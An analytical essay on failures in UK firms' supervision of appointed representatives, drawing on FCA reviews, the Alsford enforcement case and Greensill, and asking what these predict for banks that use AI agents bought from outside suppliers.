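# What Failures in Supervising Appointed Representatives Predict for Firms That Use AI Agents

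## How a firm lets others act under its authorisation

An appointed representative is a business or person that does regulated financial work in the United Kingdom without its own permission from a regulator. It works under the permission of another firm, the principal firm, which accepts responsibility for that work and has to supervise it. The permission is called authorisation in Britain and a licence in Australia, which has a similar system.

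The British arrangement dates from 1986. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which now regulates it, has repeatedly found principal firms supervising their representatives badly. Banks and insurers have now begun to use AI agents to deal with customers. These agents are software systems, built on AI models, that take actions such as sending messages or moving money. A firm may well buy an agent from another company, and forty years of experience with representatives may help predict what will go wrong when it does.

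### A car dealer and a bank

A dealership sells a company a car and guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which covers the shortfall if the car is written off and the motor insurer pays out less than the owner paid or still owes. The dealership sells the policy as a representative of ITC Compliance, which held the permissions of more than 1,000 British car retailers, according to AM Online's *Fortegra Group acquires ITC Compliance* (2022).

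The car was later written off in an accident. The insurer refused to pay because the company had used the car for private hire, and the company complained that nobody had told its director about that exclusion. The case went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Its decision, *DRN-5750688*, treats the complaint as one against ITC, and every reference to ITC includes the dealership. The ombudsman rejected the complaint in 2025. ITC told him there were no recordings of the calls, so he had to rely largely on paperwork, including a statement of the customer's needs that the representative had filled in over the phone.

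A bank can similarly buy an AI agent from a software company and let the agent deal with customers under the bank's name. The bank is then the deploying firm and the software company is the supplier. British banks are moving in this direction. In August 2026, Starling announced AI tools for everyday money tasks within an assistant its customers already had, according to *UK's Digital Bank Starling Launches AI Tools To Improve Financial Management* (Faridi, 2026). *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (Tech.eu, 2026), published the next month, describes Zopa's plan to let customers manage money more quickly. The comparison applies fully only to agents that a bank has bought, because a bank that builds its own has no outside company in the dealer's position.

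The FCA is thinking about AI agents in terms of delegation. It plans a framework for "agentic finance" that covers agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### The ban and the exemption

Section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom, or purporting to, unless they are authorised or exempt. Breaking this rule, which lawyers call the general prohibition, is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. Selling insurance for an insurer is normally a regulated activity, so a dealer who did so without being authorised or exempt would risk prosecution.

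Section 39 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* exempts appointed representatives from the need for authorisation. The representative must have a contract with an authorised firm, its principal, that permits or requires it to carry on business of a prescribed kind. The prescribed kinds include arranging insurance, advising on investments, credit broking and debt collecting, but not regulated claims management. The principal must also have accepted responsibility, in writing, for all or part of that business. A representative generally cannot hold its own authorisation, but there is an exception for firms with a limited permission for certain credit work.

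The exemption covers only the business for which the principal firm has accepted responsibility. If the principal has accepted responsibility for a dealer's sales of GAP insurance, the dealer is exempt when it makes those sales but not when it advises on pensions. The scope of appointment is the activities and customers that the agreement allows, and the courts have had to decide who is responsible when a representative goes beyond it.

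Within that scope, the principal firm is responsible for anything the representative does or fails to do, to the same extent as if the firm had expressly permitted it. When the FCA asks whether the firm has kept the rules, it treats the representative's acts and omissions as the firm's own. If the dealer hides an exclusion from a customer, the FCA treats the principal firm as having hidden it. When a court decides whether the firm has committed a criminal offence, however, it attributes the representative's knowledge or intentions to the firm only if that is reasonable in all the circumstances.

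### What the principal firm has to do

The FCA's *SUP 12 Appointed representatives*, chapter 12 of its supervision manual, sets out duties meant to prevent the events that make a firm liable. Several of these duties took their present form in December 2022, when the FCA tightened the rules.

Before appointing a full representative and throughout the appointment, the firm must establish on reasonable grounds that the representative is solvent and suitable, and that its activities pose no undue risk of harm to consumers or the market. The firm must also check that it has adequate controls over the representative's regulated work, and adequate resources to monitor that work and enforce the rules.

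In the solvency check, the FCA wants the firm to consider whether financial trouble is likely to affect how the representative does business, for instance because it has cashflow problems and cannot service its debts. The suitability check covers the character and competence of the people who run the representative, and whether they have time to do the job. The firm should also have the controls and resources to monitor the representative's regulated work as closely as if its own employees were doing it.

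Day to day, this means collecting management information (regular figures such as sales, complaints and cancellations), checking it for emerging problems, reviewing call scripts and meeting the representative. The firm should reassess its controls if the representative's business grows quickly, complaints rise or unusually many staff leave. The contract must let the firm end the appointment once it can no longer oversee the representative adequately. The FCA's *Responsibilities and how to oversee your appointed representatives* adds that the firm must notify the regulator at least 30 days before an appointment takes effect and review each representative at least once a year.

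Lighter rules apply to introducer appointed representatives, who may only introduce customers to the principal firm or its group and pass on certain promotional material.

When the Treasury consulted on reform in February 2026, any authorised firm could become a principal firm without additional permission, as Freeths' *HM Treasury unveils landmark overhaul of the Appointed Representatives Regime* explains. The Treasury proposed a separate permission for the role, but it would treat existing principal firms as already having it.

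### The size of the regime and the case for it

At the end of September 2026, 2,380 principal firms were responsible for 33,311 appointed representatives, an average of 14 each. Of these representatives, 20,433 were full representatives and 12,878 were introducers, according to FCA figures in Professional Adviser's *AR numbers fall despite generating £13bn in regulated revenue* (30 November 2026). Six months earlier, the FCA's *Appointed representatives data* had shown 20,728 full representatives and 12,619 introducers, so the fall in the total came entirely from full representatives.

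The long decline in the number of representatives has been in general insurance and protection, where it fell from nearly 18,000 to 6,729 in the ten years to September 2026 (Kenning, 2026, *GI ARs number continues downward march*). But representatives of all kinds earned about £13.1 billion from regulated financial services in 2025, up 7.3% on 2024, and a further £24.5 billion from unregulated financial services. Insurance and protection made up £4.0 billion of the regulated total and consumer finance £3.3 billion. The FCA thinks rising revenue and falling numbers suggest that regulated business is concentrating in fewer relationships.

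The argument for the regime is mostly about cost. A&O Shearman's *Mind the gap(s)! HM Treasury policy statement on the Appointed Representatives regime* describes it as a cost-effective route for businesses that lack the resources or inclination to seek authorisation. An obvious example is a car dealer that sells insurance as a sideline. If every such business had to get its own authorisation, some would stop selling, and customers would have fewer places to buy. The Treasury credits the regime with supporting innovation, competition and customer choice, and its 2026 proposals leave the regime's broad scope unchanged.

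Many of these arrangements cause no harm. A badly supervised representative may still treat its customers properly. In the ITC case, for example, there were no recordings, but the ombudsman found no mis-selling. Some principal firms also supervise well. The FCA's *Principals and their appointed representatives in the general insurance sector* (2016) severely criticised most of the firms it examined, but found that a minority understood their representatives and managed the risks effectively. The FCA chose the firms it reviewed partly by risk, so a failure rate from this kind of review should not be taken as the rate for all principal firms.

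### What the comparison with AI agents claims

A third-party AI agent is one that a company gets from another company and uses under its own name and authority. The claim is that a bank with such an agent is in roughly the same position as a principal firm, and is likely to neglect supervising the agent for the same reasons. Customers deal with the agent only because it speaks for the bank, and no employee attends its conversations. The bank remains responsible for the agent, whoever wrote the software.

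Section 39 exempts a "person", which for the FCA can be a company, a partnership or an individual in business. Software is none of these, so a bank cannot make an AI agent its appointed representative. A bank that uses an AI agent is carrying on its own business. It is directly responsible for that business, and section 39 is not needed to make it so.

ITC had no recording of what the dealer said on the phone, whereas an AI agent's conversations can leave a complete log. If a bank keeps that log and still misses a problem, it will have had the evidence and failed to read it. Principal firms also charge their representatives for the appointment, as A&O Shearman notes, while a bank pays its AI supplier.

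The word "agent" causes some confusion because it means different things in law and computer science. In law, an agent is someone who can act for another, the principal, in a way that binds the principal. A principal firm can be liable for its representative under this general law of agency as well as under section 39, and Freeths lists the two as separate grounds. AI agents take their name from computer science, where an agent is a program that acts on its surroundings. Calling software an agent does not give it legal standing or settle whether its promises bind the bank.

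### A tool, an outsourced service or an insider

There are other things to compare an AI agent with, and they lead to different expectations.

An AI agent chooses among actions and may answer the same question in different ways, so a test before launch covers much less of its behaviour than it would for the rest of a bank's software. This is a problem for treating the agent as a tool whose failures are defects. With a tool such as a mortgage calculator, nobody worries about whether it is exceeding its authority. The same fault would reach every customer in the same situation, and testing before launch and care over updates should catch most faults.

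If an AI agent is an outsourced service, the expected problems are with the contract and the bank's dependence on the supplier. The supplier would share too little information, the bank would have weak rights to inspect, leaving would be expensive, and one supplier's fault would affect many banks at once. Outsourcing is the closest alternative to the comparison with appointed representatives. In 2016 the FCA recalled that its earlier review of outsourcing in general insurance had found that firms did not always understand and meet their obligations. Both comparisons therefore predict neglect, so evidence that banks neglect their AI suppliers will not by itself show which comparison is the better guide.

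One can also compare an AI agent to an employee or other insider with access to the bank's systems. Like an insider, the agent may make mistakes, have too much access or be hijacked by outsiders. The remedies are narrow permissions, close monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent. In its standard for representatives, the FCA already asks firms to supervise them like employees.

The history of appointed representatives gives reason to doubt that a bank will watch its AI agents closely simply because it will have to pay for their mistakes. Principal firms were liable for their representatives under rules that the FCA called clear and longstanding, yet some still did not seem to understand the full extent of their obligations. According to A&O Shearman, an increase in cases against principal firms brought no marked improvement.

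### How to judge a prediction

Two arrangements can look alike but fail for different reasons. A prediction about AI agents based on a failure to supervise appointed representatives is therefore sound only if the cause of that failure is also present when firms use AI agents.

The FCA tells firms to look at a representative's finances because one that cannot pay its debts has a reason to push unsuitable products. An AI agent has no debts, so the record of indebted representatives gives no reason to expect this of it, although its instructions or training might still lead it to push such products. If the agent's supplier is short of money, the likely result is a different failure, such as poor support or a sudden shutdown.

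Failures in monitoring are harder to predict. Suppose principal firms listened to few sales calls because listening takes staff time. Whether firms would also neglect to monitor AI agents would then depend on how much staff time it takes to review the agents' logs, and on whether other software can review them well enough. A regulator can observe that a firm did not listen to calls but usually has to infer why, so a prediction based on that cause is less certain than the finding itself. Where regulators have already examined how firms supervise AI from outside suppliers, their findings should count for more than any comparison with appointed representatives.

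## What the UK regulator found in insurance in 2016

In July 2016 the FCA published TR16/6, its review of how principal firms in general insurance supervised their appointed representatives. General insurance includes car, home, travel and warranty policies. The FCA had already found firms in this market that misunderstood their duties, and customers who had lost out as a result. The review covered the whole relationship, from the first checks on a representative to the end of the appointment.

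### How the FCA studied the firms

The FCA began with an online survey of 190 principal firms that had networks of representatives. The FCA Handbook generally defines a network as at least five representatives, or fewer if they have 26 or more individual sellers between them. The firms reported more than 6,000 representatives, with 75,000 sellers at 15,000 sites. Together they sold over 10 million policies a year.

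The FCA then chose 15 of these firms for close study, selecting them by risk and for a mix of business models, products, sales methods and network sizes. Together, the firms had 783 representatives. One firm left the market during the review, so the FCA visited the other 14, along with 25 representatives. Its staff interviewed managers, read contracts and customer files, and listened to sales calls.

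Because the 15 firms were chosen by risk, they are good evidence of how supervision fails but poor evidence of how often it does. According to the FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2017), about 1,668 general insurance firms had representatives, so the 15 were less than 1% of the total. The 15 also had unusually large networks, averaging 52 representatives each, compared with about 32 in the survey.

The survey is better evidence of ordinary practice, at least among firms with networks. But the firms supplied the figures themselves, and the FCA doubted the quality of some of the data.

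The FCA often reported that a firm "could not demonstrate" something, which would also be true of a firm that had checked a representative properly but kept no record. The evidence is stronger in some of the individual cases, because FCA staff heard the calls or found the forged signatures themselves.

### Cheap revenue

One firm admitted to the FCA that it had seen its representatives as a "cash-free investment", and another had seen them as a way to "grow revenue without investing resources". Most of the 15 firms did not seem to have thought through what a properly supervised network would cost. When the FCA asked, about a third accepted that they could not afford to keep some or all of their representatives if they supervised them as closely as the risks required.

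This explanation for the poor supervision comes from the firms themselves. For that third, limited supervision helped make the arrangement profitable.

Five of the 15 firms were mainly wholesale intermediaries, which distribute insurance through other authorised firms. Three of the five had taken on representatives to sell to the public, a business they did not know, and regarded this as another way of delegating authority. The FCA thought they had not recognised the responsibility they were taking on. An authorised firm has to follow the rules in its own right, whereas a representative's sales are legally the principal firm's own.

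Three more were hosts, a type of firm also found in investment management. Hosts can come to think of themselves as selling a compliance service to their representatives. The FCA did not object to the model in principle, but these three did not always know what their representatives were doing.

Networks also grew faster than the staff who supervised them. About half of the 15 firms acknowledged that they needed to put more resources into overseeing their existing representatives, yet had appointed new ones within the previous six months.

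### Checks before appointment

Most firms made some basic checks before signing up a representative. The FCA found that these were often a tick-box exercise, relying on narrow financial measures that gave firms no real understanding of whether the representative was suitable. Firms usually looked only at the company, with little or no evidence that they had checked its owners or senior managers. Accounts will not show that a director has a history of mis-selling. Firms also made these checks only at appointment, although they have a duty to keep making them.

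About a quarter of the firms had representatives whose main or only business was insurance. Everyone in a governing role at such a representative needed the FCA's approval, but almost all of these representatives had approval for just one director.

Firms often applied the same procedure to every representative, regardless of what it sold or how. Some never considered how the representative paid its sellers, or whether anyone on their own staff could supervise that kind of business.

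For example, a small wholesale firm in the London insurance market made limited, standard checks on representatives that sold a wide range of products. At one representative, the FCA found activities and product lines that the firm had not fully considered, and signs of potential mis-selling. The firm admitted that it had not understood everything this representative did and could not supervise all of it. It agreed to stop some of the activities immediately.

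### Vague contracts and shared representatives

The contract sets the scope of a representative's appointment, so a vague contract makes it hard to tell when the representative has exceeded that scope. Many of the contracts the FCA read were generic. They did not cover all the regulated work the representative was doing or state what it must not do. As a result, some representatives did regulated work that the firm had never meant to allow.

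One firm had adapted a standard terms-of-business agreement instead of drafting a proper contract of appointment. The FCA saw a material risk that the appointment was invalid, which would have left the representative trading without authorisation or exemption. Other firms had suitable contracts but did not use them to supervise their representatives.

Some of the work went beyond the firm's own permissions. A managing general agent, which arranges insurance on behalf of insurers, had no permission to advise customers, but one of its representatives did so. An outside company was also making sales without being authorised or exempt.

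A representative may have several principal firms, but those firms must sign an agreement that sets out what each is responsible for and names one as the lead. In the survey, firms reported 110 representatives with more than one principal. The FCA found over 230 on the Financial Services Register, the public list of firms and representatives. More than half of the shared representatives may therefore have had no valid agreement. One firm told the FCA that other firms were signing up its representatives without contacting it first.

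Any of these firms could have checked the register. Without an agreement, each could assume that another was supervising the representative, and a customer with a complaint might find that none of them would accept it.

One of the 15 firms, an insurance intermediary, also had not noticed that its professional indemnity insurance did not explicitly cover its representatives' conduct.

### Few visits and little information

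The 190 firms in the survey made 1,360 compliance visits in a year to representatives with 15,000 sites, so they visited at most about 9% of the sites. Firms can monitor in other ways, and one visit to a head office may cover several branches. But according to the FCA, about 650 of the representatives had also gone a year without a financial assessment.

One firm had more than 50 representatives, with 2,761 sellers at 172 locations, and a single person oversaw them part-time. Customers received incorrect documents, and some sellers were breaking the law without knowing it because they were neither authorised nor exempt.

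Most of the 15 firms lacked the resources to monitor their representatives effectively. Many of the people in charge of appointing and monitoring them had little or no regulatory knowledge or training. Over half of the firms could not show that they watched riskier representatives more closely than others.

Many representatives set sales targets and paid incentives, but most principal firms had no management information on these or their effect on sales. Complaint figures could be misleadingly low when representatives recorded complaints poorly. A manager at one representative told the FCA that its staff would not previously have known how to identify an expression of dissatisfaction, or that they needed to record it. The FCA's planned visit prompted the representative to revise its procedure, and the number of recorded complaints then rose substantially.

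Firms did not always act on a problem when they learned of it. One had no evidence of its own monitoring, so it sent the FCA the insurer's audit of the representative. The audit raised serious concerns about sales practices and recommended changes, but the firm had done nothing to make sure the representative made them. The FCA found mis-selling at the representative, some of which the firm could have prevented by acting on the audit.

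The FCA offered three explanations for such inaction: the firm did not understand how serious the problem was, lacked the resources to deal with it, or was reluctant to challenge a powerful representative.

### Too much trust in IT systems

Many of the firms controlled certain activities mainly through IT systems, which took sellers through a set process and left an audit trail. The FCA thought these systems were often helpful, but some firms did little other monitoring, even though a seller could complete every step on screen while departing from the script.

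Three firms had representatives that sold GAP and other motor insurance through systems the firms provided. Since September 2015, FCA rules had required sellers to leave a delay between offering GAP insurance and completing the sale. The FCA found that sellers at one representative had forged customers' signatures to make the paperwork comply, and that the principal firm's monitoring had not detected this. Some customers may have bought a policy without knowing it, although the file appeared to show that they had agreed.

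A host for insurance brokers required most of its representatives to use its core broking system, where it could monitor what they did. It also took on some whose business did not fit the system, but did not adjust its monitoring for them. The FCA was concerned about workarounds and unapproved versions of important sales documents, which the host had either missed or tolerated.

### Alsford Page & Gems

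The FCA did not name the firms in TR16/6, but it later identified one of them in an enforcement case. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2021), Alsford Page & Gems was a wholesale broker in the Lloyd's of London market, where its clients were insurance professionals. In 2013 it began selling extended warranties to the public on products such as televisions and satellite equipment. It sold these through six representatives, which mostly cold-called people at home during the day, many of whom were likely to be elderly or vulnerable.

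Alsford gave the representatives a script and relied on them to check their own calls, each using its own checklist. Two of the five checklists the FCA reviewed had no item on whether the seller had followed the script.

One representative consistently reported that it had monitored 100% of its sales calls and that none had departed from the script. The FCA reviewed 25 of its calls and found that the seller had not fully followed the script in any of them, and that 14 involved clear or potential harm to the customer. Such perfect figures should have made Alsford suspicious, especially as its own staff had noted problems with the script when they visited this representative.

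Those visits took place about twice a year. Alsford's staff listened to around 60 calls each time, without a checklist and without keeping a record. Each representative made tens of thousands of calls a month, so Alsford heard fewer than one in a thousand. It also received the reasons customers gave for cancelling, which included dementia and already having cover, but did not analyse them.

The FCA reviewed 150 calls across the six representatives that had ended in a sale. Only three calls fully complied with its rules for selling insurance. About 90% involved potential harm to the customer, including 20 calls where the harm was clear. In 64 calls there were signs that the customer was vulnerable, and in 38 of these the seller ignored them. One confused customer kept saying "no, no" and hung up, but the seller rang back and took payment.

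The calls were recorded, so Alsford could have heard what the FCA later heard. This suggests that a complete log of an AI agent's conversations will not be enough for a bank to supervise it.

Cost may explain why nobody listened to the calls. Alsford earned £399,902 in brokerage fees from the warranties over about three years, or roughly £133,000 a year. When the FCA worked out what TR16/6 would cost firms, it estimated that an experienced compliance employee cost about £100,000 a year. Employing one would have used up most of the fees each year, and that person could have listened to only a tiny share of the calls.

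In 2021 the FCA publicly censured Alsford. It would have fined the firm £670,600, but accepted that this would cause serious financial hardship. Alsford agreed to pay customers restitution equal to its brokerage fees, and its parent company provided the money.

### Conflicts of interest and powerful representatives

About half of the firms in the review did not separate monitoring representatives from managing the commercial relationship with them. They often regarded a representative mainly as a client. In some firms, the same person had to monitor a representative and win more business from it.

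In one case, an outsider introduced a firm to several representatives that sold warranties by phone. The firm appointed them and hired the introducer to manage them. It paid the introducer according to how much business the representatives produced, and also put the introducer in charge of appointing and monitoring them. When the firm later added similar representatives, the introducer did the due diligence on those too. The FCA found no evidence of proper checks or effective monitoring, and the firm had failed to deal with the harm mis-selling caused customers.

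Another firm relied on one of its representatives to monitor several others, although they had common owners or shared interests. The firm did not properly check the quality of this monitoring.

About half of the firms also had representatives they were poorly placed to control. Often the representative was the larger business and controlled the relationship with customers. For example, a retailer that sells insurance as a sideline may have far more money and staff than the broker responsible for supervising it. Some representatives could dictate terms to the firm whose permission they were using.

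One firm discovered mis-selling, including a falsified customer document, at a motor dealer in its network. The dealer objected to disciplining the employee involved, and the firm did not insist. The firm also left the dealer to contact the affected customers and decide whether they needed compensation. The firm already knew about the problem, so better monitoring would not have helped.

### Missing records when an appointment ended

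When an appointment ends, the principal firm still has to complete any outstanding regulated business and meet its obligations to customers. About half of the firms lacked access to the complete records of all their representatives, including customer records, and the FCA warned that these firms might be unable to meet those obligations.

During the review, one firm learned of serious problems at some of its representatives, including mis-selling, and tried to end their appointments immediately. But it did not have full access to their records and could not provide the products and services that customers had paid for. Dismissing the representatives, which is meant to be the firm's ultimate sanction, would therefore have left customers worse off.

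### What happened to customers

The FCA saw examples of potential mis-selling and harm to customers at a third of the 15 firms. The firms had not previously identified most of these problems. Some customers had bought policies that they might not need or might be unable to claim on. The FCA also found significant evidence that mis-selling by one firm's representatives had actually harmed customers.

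The worst sales were phone sales of warranties. One representative had automated important parts of its script with a recorded message, but the recording didn't work, so every sales call for two months left those parts out. At some representatives, sellers routinely gave customers the impression that they were calling from the company that had sold them the appliance. One of these representatives had bought data that showed only that a person owned a television, and used it to sell insurance for satellite boxes and dishes.

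Some representatives sold people with existing medical conditions a standard travel insurance policy that excluded those conditions, and expected them to contact another company for the missing cover. In some cases, the principal firm had no process for making sure they did. One firm had changed nothing even after this arrangement had gone wrong for a customer.

Customers' money was also at risk. An insurer can agree to treat a premium as received once an intermediary has it, which protects the customer if the intermediary loses the money. At a third of the firms, some representatives had made their own agreements with insurers or managing general agents. The FCA found that some of these firms had assumed the agreements gave this protection but had not read them.

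### The firms that did well

The FCA found that firms were generally better able to show that they had suitable controls when their representatives' business was similar to their own, because the firms already understood what could go wrong.

One firm trained its representatives' sellers in the full range of risks, including how to deal with vulnerable customers, and then kept testing their competence in several ways. Most other firms said training was a priority, but did not assess competence or did not check whether sellers applied the training.

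Fewer than a quarter of the firms had suitable processes for finding out how customers had fared. Those that did used complaints and claims data to trace problems to their causes, and were then better able to show that they had improved their products, sales processes and handling of complaints and claims.

These examples do not prove that any one practice prevents mis-selling, because the FCA described only a handful of firms, and a firm that trains sellers well may be careful in other ways too. The FCA often found weak controls even in firms that better understood their representatives and the risks involved.

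### What the FCA did

The FCA intervened at five of the 15 firms, and all five agreed to stop taking on new representatives. Two also had to stop sales by certain representatives or sales of certain products. The FCA commissioned independent expert reports on two firms and asked all five for plans to put things right.

In a letter to the chief executives of principal firms in general insurance, the FCA (2016) said that their responsibility included making sure customers received compensation, whatever the terms of their contracts with representatives. A firm could then try to recover the money from the representative.

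The FCA then examined six more firms, all insurance intermediaries in the London market, where it had identified a specific risk in firms that had branched out into networks of representatives. It found the same failings, including inadequate due diligence, and many examples of potential mis-selling of warranties, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA provides update on follow-up work on general insurance appointed representatives* (2017). By June 2017 it had visited 20 firms and restricted seven. The failings therefore went beyond the original sample, but the six additional firms were a high-risk group.

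TR16/6 introduced no new rules, but the FCA expected firms to compare their own practices with its findings. The FCA did not introduce stricter rules until 2022, and in 2024 it reviewed how firms were following them.

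## Firms paid by the representatives they supervise: investment hosting and Greensill

Only three of the 15 firms in the 2016 insurance review were hosts, which let other businesses use their authorisation for a fee. Hosting was growing quickly in investment management, and in 2019 the FCA published a review of principal firms in that sector. Two years later Greensill Capital, a finance group that had placed one of its companies with a host, collapsed, and Parliament began asking what purpose the appointed representatives regime served.

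### How a host makes its money

An insurer can appoint representatives to sell its policies, but a host usually has no products of its own for them to sell. The FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (2021) describes a host as a firm that oversees other businesses' use of its permissions and does no substantive part of the regulated work itself. These businesses are generally unconnected with the host and may work in quite different markets. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, spoke of firms that "do nothing else but rent out their licence" in his evidence for the Treasury Committee's *Work of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2021).

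New fund managers are typical customers. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they use hosts to start work without the long wait for their own authorisation, and to learn under a more experienced firm.

The fees give the host a reason to be lenient. A host with 20 representatives who pay equal fees loses 5% of its fee income if it dismisses one. It also forgoes fees when it turns away a doubtful applicant, and it pays for supervision out of the same fees. An insurer that drops a bad representative also loses sales, but it still has an insurance business. The FCA thinks that a firm that relies on its representatives for income may be less able or willing to supervise them well, or to act quickly when they cause harm.

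Liability should still give a host reason to supervise carefully, since one large claim could cost it more than years of fees. But the host collects fees regularly and may never face such a claim.

### The 2019 review

Investment firms had accepted responsibility for more than 1,000 representatives, some of which dealt with ordinary investors. The FCA surveyed 338 principal firms, each with one to 80 representatives, for its *Review of principal firms in the investment management sector*. It visited 15 of them for a detailed review and examined the financial resources of 33 firms.

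The FCA mostly said that its findings applied to "most", "many" or "some" firms, without giving numbers. It also rarely separated hosts from other principal firms, so the review is not evidence that hosts were worse.

Most firms had weak or under-developed governance. Many had not properly considered whether they could supervise a representative before appointing it, and some misunderstood its business. Some used generic contracts that let representatives do more regulated work than their business required. Some also took on representatives rapidly without improving their controls to match.

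Firms often monitored their representatives through high-level attestations, in which the representatives declared that they were following the rules. Some firms never questioned these declarations, and the FCA found little evidence of firms reviewing client files. At one firm, some representatives did work outside the firm's own permission, which broke the general prohibition.

None of the firms regularly checked its representatives' websites, although some of the sites carried promotions that broke the rules or misstated the representative's status. Reading a website costs very little, so expense probably doesn't fully explain the poor monitoring.

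In fund management, hosts also supervised people whose usual employer was the host's paying customer. A representative cannot lawfully manage investments, so the host became the fund's legal manager and the representative became its adviser. The representative then seconded staff to the host, and these staff chose the fund's investments in the host's name. Some of these funds traded daily, but some hosts checked the trading only once a month.

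Some firms had obvious conflicts of interest but had recorded none. Many called their representatives "clients". Some management information packs seemed to give more prominence to commercial arrangements, and to whether representatives had paid that month's fees, than to how representatives had behaved. This is the review's most direct evidence that revenue competed with supervision for managers' attention, though it does not prove that any manager overlooked misconduct to keep a fee.

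### Too little capital to pay for mistakes

Principal firms need money to compensate customers for their representatives' mistakes, but most were not assessing the risks that their representatives created for them.

Where the FCA examined firms' own assessments of their financial resources, more than 90% failed its "use test". To pass, a board must show that it understands the firm's risks, what the firm is doing about them and which risks it is willing to take. If all 33 firms had an assessment, at least 30 failed.

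Many firms relied on professional indemnity insurance, but these policies exclude many of the things that can go wrong. Rathi also told MPs that hosts were exempt from certain capital requirements. This weakens the argument that liability will make a host careful, because a firm with little capital can lose only what it has.

Some firms had also left their representatives' revenue out of the figures the FCA uses to set its annual fees, so they paid too little and other firms made up the difference.

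### What the FCA made firms do

The FCA found that some retail investors had lost money because they did not get the protection of its rules. It intervened at several firms in the sample. Some agreed to remove representatives or stop taking on new ones, and the FCA asked some to take representatives off the register. It also commissioned two independent expert reports, partly to find out whether customers had suffered harm.

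In a letter to chief executives, the FCA (2019) told all principal firms in the sector to find and fix their shortcomings. It said a firm that still could not show it was following the rules and managing the risks should consider ending its relationships with representatives. A host that ended those relationships might have to close down.

### The halo effect

A customer who finds an appointed representative on the Financial Services Register may assume that the FCA has vetted it and that the usual protections cover everything it does. The law firm TLT calls this the "halo effect" in *FCA puts inactive appointed representatives under the microscope*, and considers it particularly dangerous when a representative works outside the regulated activities its appointment covers.

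Representatives in the 2019 review were marketing themselves as investment managers, wealth managers and stockbrokers, which suggested they could do more than any principal firm could lawfully accept responsibility for. Several firms had also left representatives on the register for long periods while believing them to be dormant. A dormant representative could start trading again at any time, unsupervised.

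The worst abuse involved contracts for difference, which are bets on the price of an asset the customer does not own. Several providers had recently registered representatives, most with overseas owners. The UK directors typically took no part in the day-to-day business, and most of the companies had no UK bank account. Most were inactive but paid their principal firms relatively high fees.

The FCA found that overseas businesses with names very similar to the representatives' were quoting the representatives' registration numbers on foreign websites. Many of these businesses were linked to the representatives by ownership. Investors abroad may have wrongly thought they were dealing with a company on the UK register. The representatives' owners were probably paying for the listing on the register. A representative that does no business but pays high fees ought to make its principal firm suspicious,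 but the principal firms' due diligence and monitoring had missed the problem. After the FCA intervened, some principal firms removed all their representatives from the register.

A supplier of AI agents could benefit similarly by advertising that a well-known bank uses its software, even if the bank has never examined the supplier's other products. This is only an inference from the comparison.

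### Greensill and Mirabella

Greensill's main business was supply chain finance. In its usual form, a finance company pays a supplier's invoice early and collects the money from the supplier's customer when the invoice falls due. Greensill raised much of the money by selling investors notes backed by these debts.

The FCA's *Greensill Capital* (2021), a letter to the Treasury Committee, explains what two of Greensill's British companies did. Greensill Capital UK, the parent, provided the finance and structured the notes. Neither activity required authorisation, so the FCA supervised the parent only for compliance with money laundering rules. Its subsidiary, Greensill Capital Securities, arranged the notes and distributed them to institutional investors. This work was regulated, and the subsidiary did it as an appointed representative of Mirabella Advisers, a host, from 10 August 2017.

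Mirabella had permission to advise on investments and arrange deals in them. Under section 39 it was responsible for the business it had accepted from the subsidiary. That business did not include the parent's lending.

Lex Greensill, the group's founder, gave his account of the collapse in evidence for the Treasury Committee's *Lessons from Greensill Capital* (2021). Many investors would buy the debts only with insurance against default. The main insurer did not renew its cover, which expired at the beginning of March 2021. Credit Suisse, whose funds had been buying the notes, stopped providing money. Mirabella ended the subsidiary's appointment on 5 March, and three days later the parent went into administration, a form of insolvency.

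Investors in the Credit Suisse funds and depositors at Greensill's bank in Germany bore most of the losses, according to GTR's *No need for supply chain finance reforms, Greensill inquiry concludes*. The FCA said in its response to the Treasury Committee that nobody had sold the notes directly to retail customers in the UK.

### Whose failure was it?

Lex Greensill blamed the insurer's withdrawal on the pandemic, Greensill's heavy exposure to some large customers, and the German regulator's actions. All of these concern the lending business or its funding, so even perfect supervision by Mirabella would not have stopped the insurer from withdrawing.

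The committee was also troubled by "prospective receivables", which were advances against sales that a customer expected to make. It thought these were much riskier than ordinary supply chain finance and closer to unsecured lending. Whether the advances were appropriate would depend largely on whether investors had the information to understand what they were buying.

Mirabella's responsibilities as host came closest to the lending when its representative distributed notes whose value depended on the parent's loans. Mirabella did not have to approve those loans, but a careful host would have wanted to know whether investors were getting an accurate description of the notes.

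The FCA announced in May 2021 that it was investigating how Mirabella had supervised the subsidiary. According to its *Closure of investigation into Mirabella Advisors LLP*, the FCA closed the case after identifying no breaches "that require further action". Mirabella had applied to cancel its authorisation, and by 12 September 2025 it no longer provided financial services. The FCA did not publish an account of what Mirabella had checked or discuss its fees. Greensill is therefore poor evidence that hosts neglect supervision to protect their income, although critics of the regime often cite it.

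Mirabella defended its standards before Greensill collapsed. The FCA visited Mirabella for the investment review and sent it suggestions in mid-2018, when the Greensill subsidiary was already one of its representatives. In *Mirabella's Response to the FCA's review of principal firms*, Vittoria called these suggestions "minor" and wrote that Mirabella had adopted them. Vittoria also rejected press reports that all such firms were failing, and said that Mirabella had always valued quality and compliance. The article appeared in the week the FCA published its review, almost two years before Greensill failed, so it was not a response to questions about Greensill.

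### What the Treasury Committee concluded

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee said in a July 2021 report that people might be using the regime for purposes "well beyond those for which it was originally designed". Rathi had told the committee the regime was meant for door-to-door insurance sellers, sole traders and self-employed mortgage brokers. The committee recommended that the FCA and the Treasury consider reforms to limit the regime's scope and reduce opportunities for abuse. It did not think Greensill's failure showed a need to regulate supply chain finance.

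Both bodies agreed to review the regime, though the FCA said it had been working on the problem before Greensill failed. The FCA could already stop a new firm from becoming a host by refusing to authorise it, as it did with Alexander Jon Compliance Consulting in May 2022, according to Motor Finance Online. Firms that are already authorised are harder to stop. In its perimeter report, the FCA lists its limited ability to scrutinise a firm's suitability as a principal among the risks that need new legislation. The Treasury's proposed permission would address this.

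### Do specialists supervise better?

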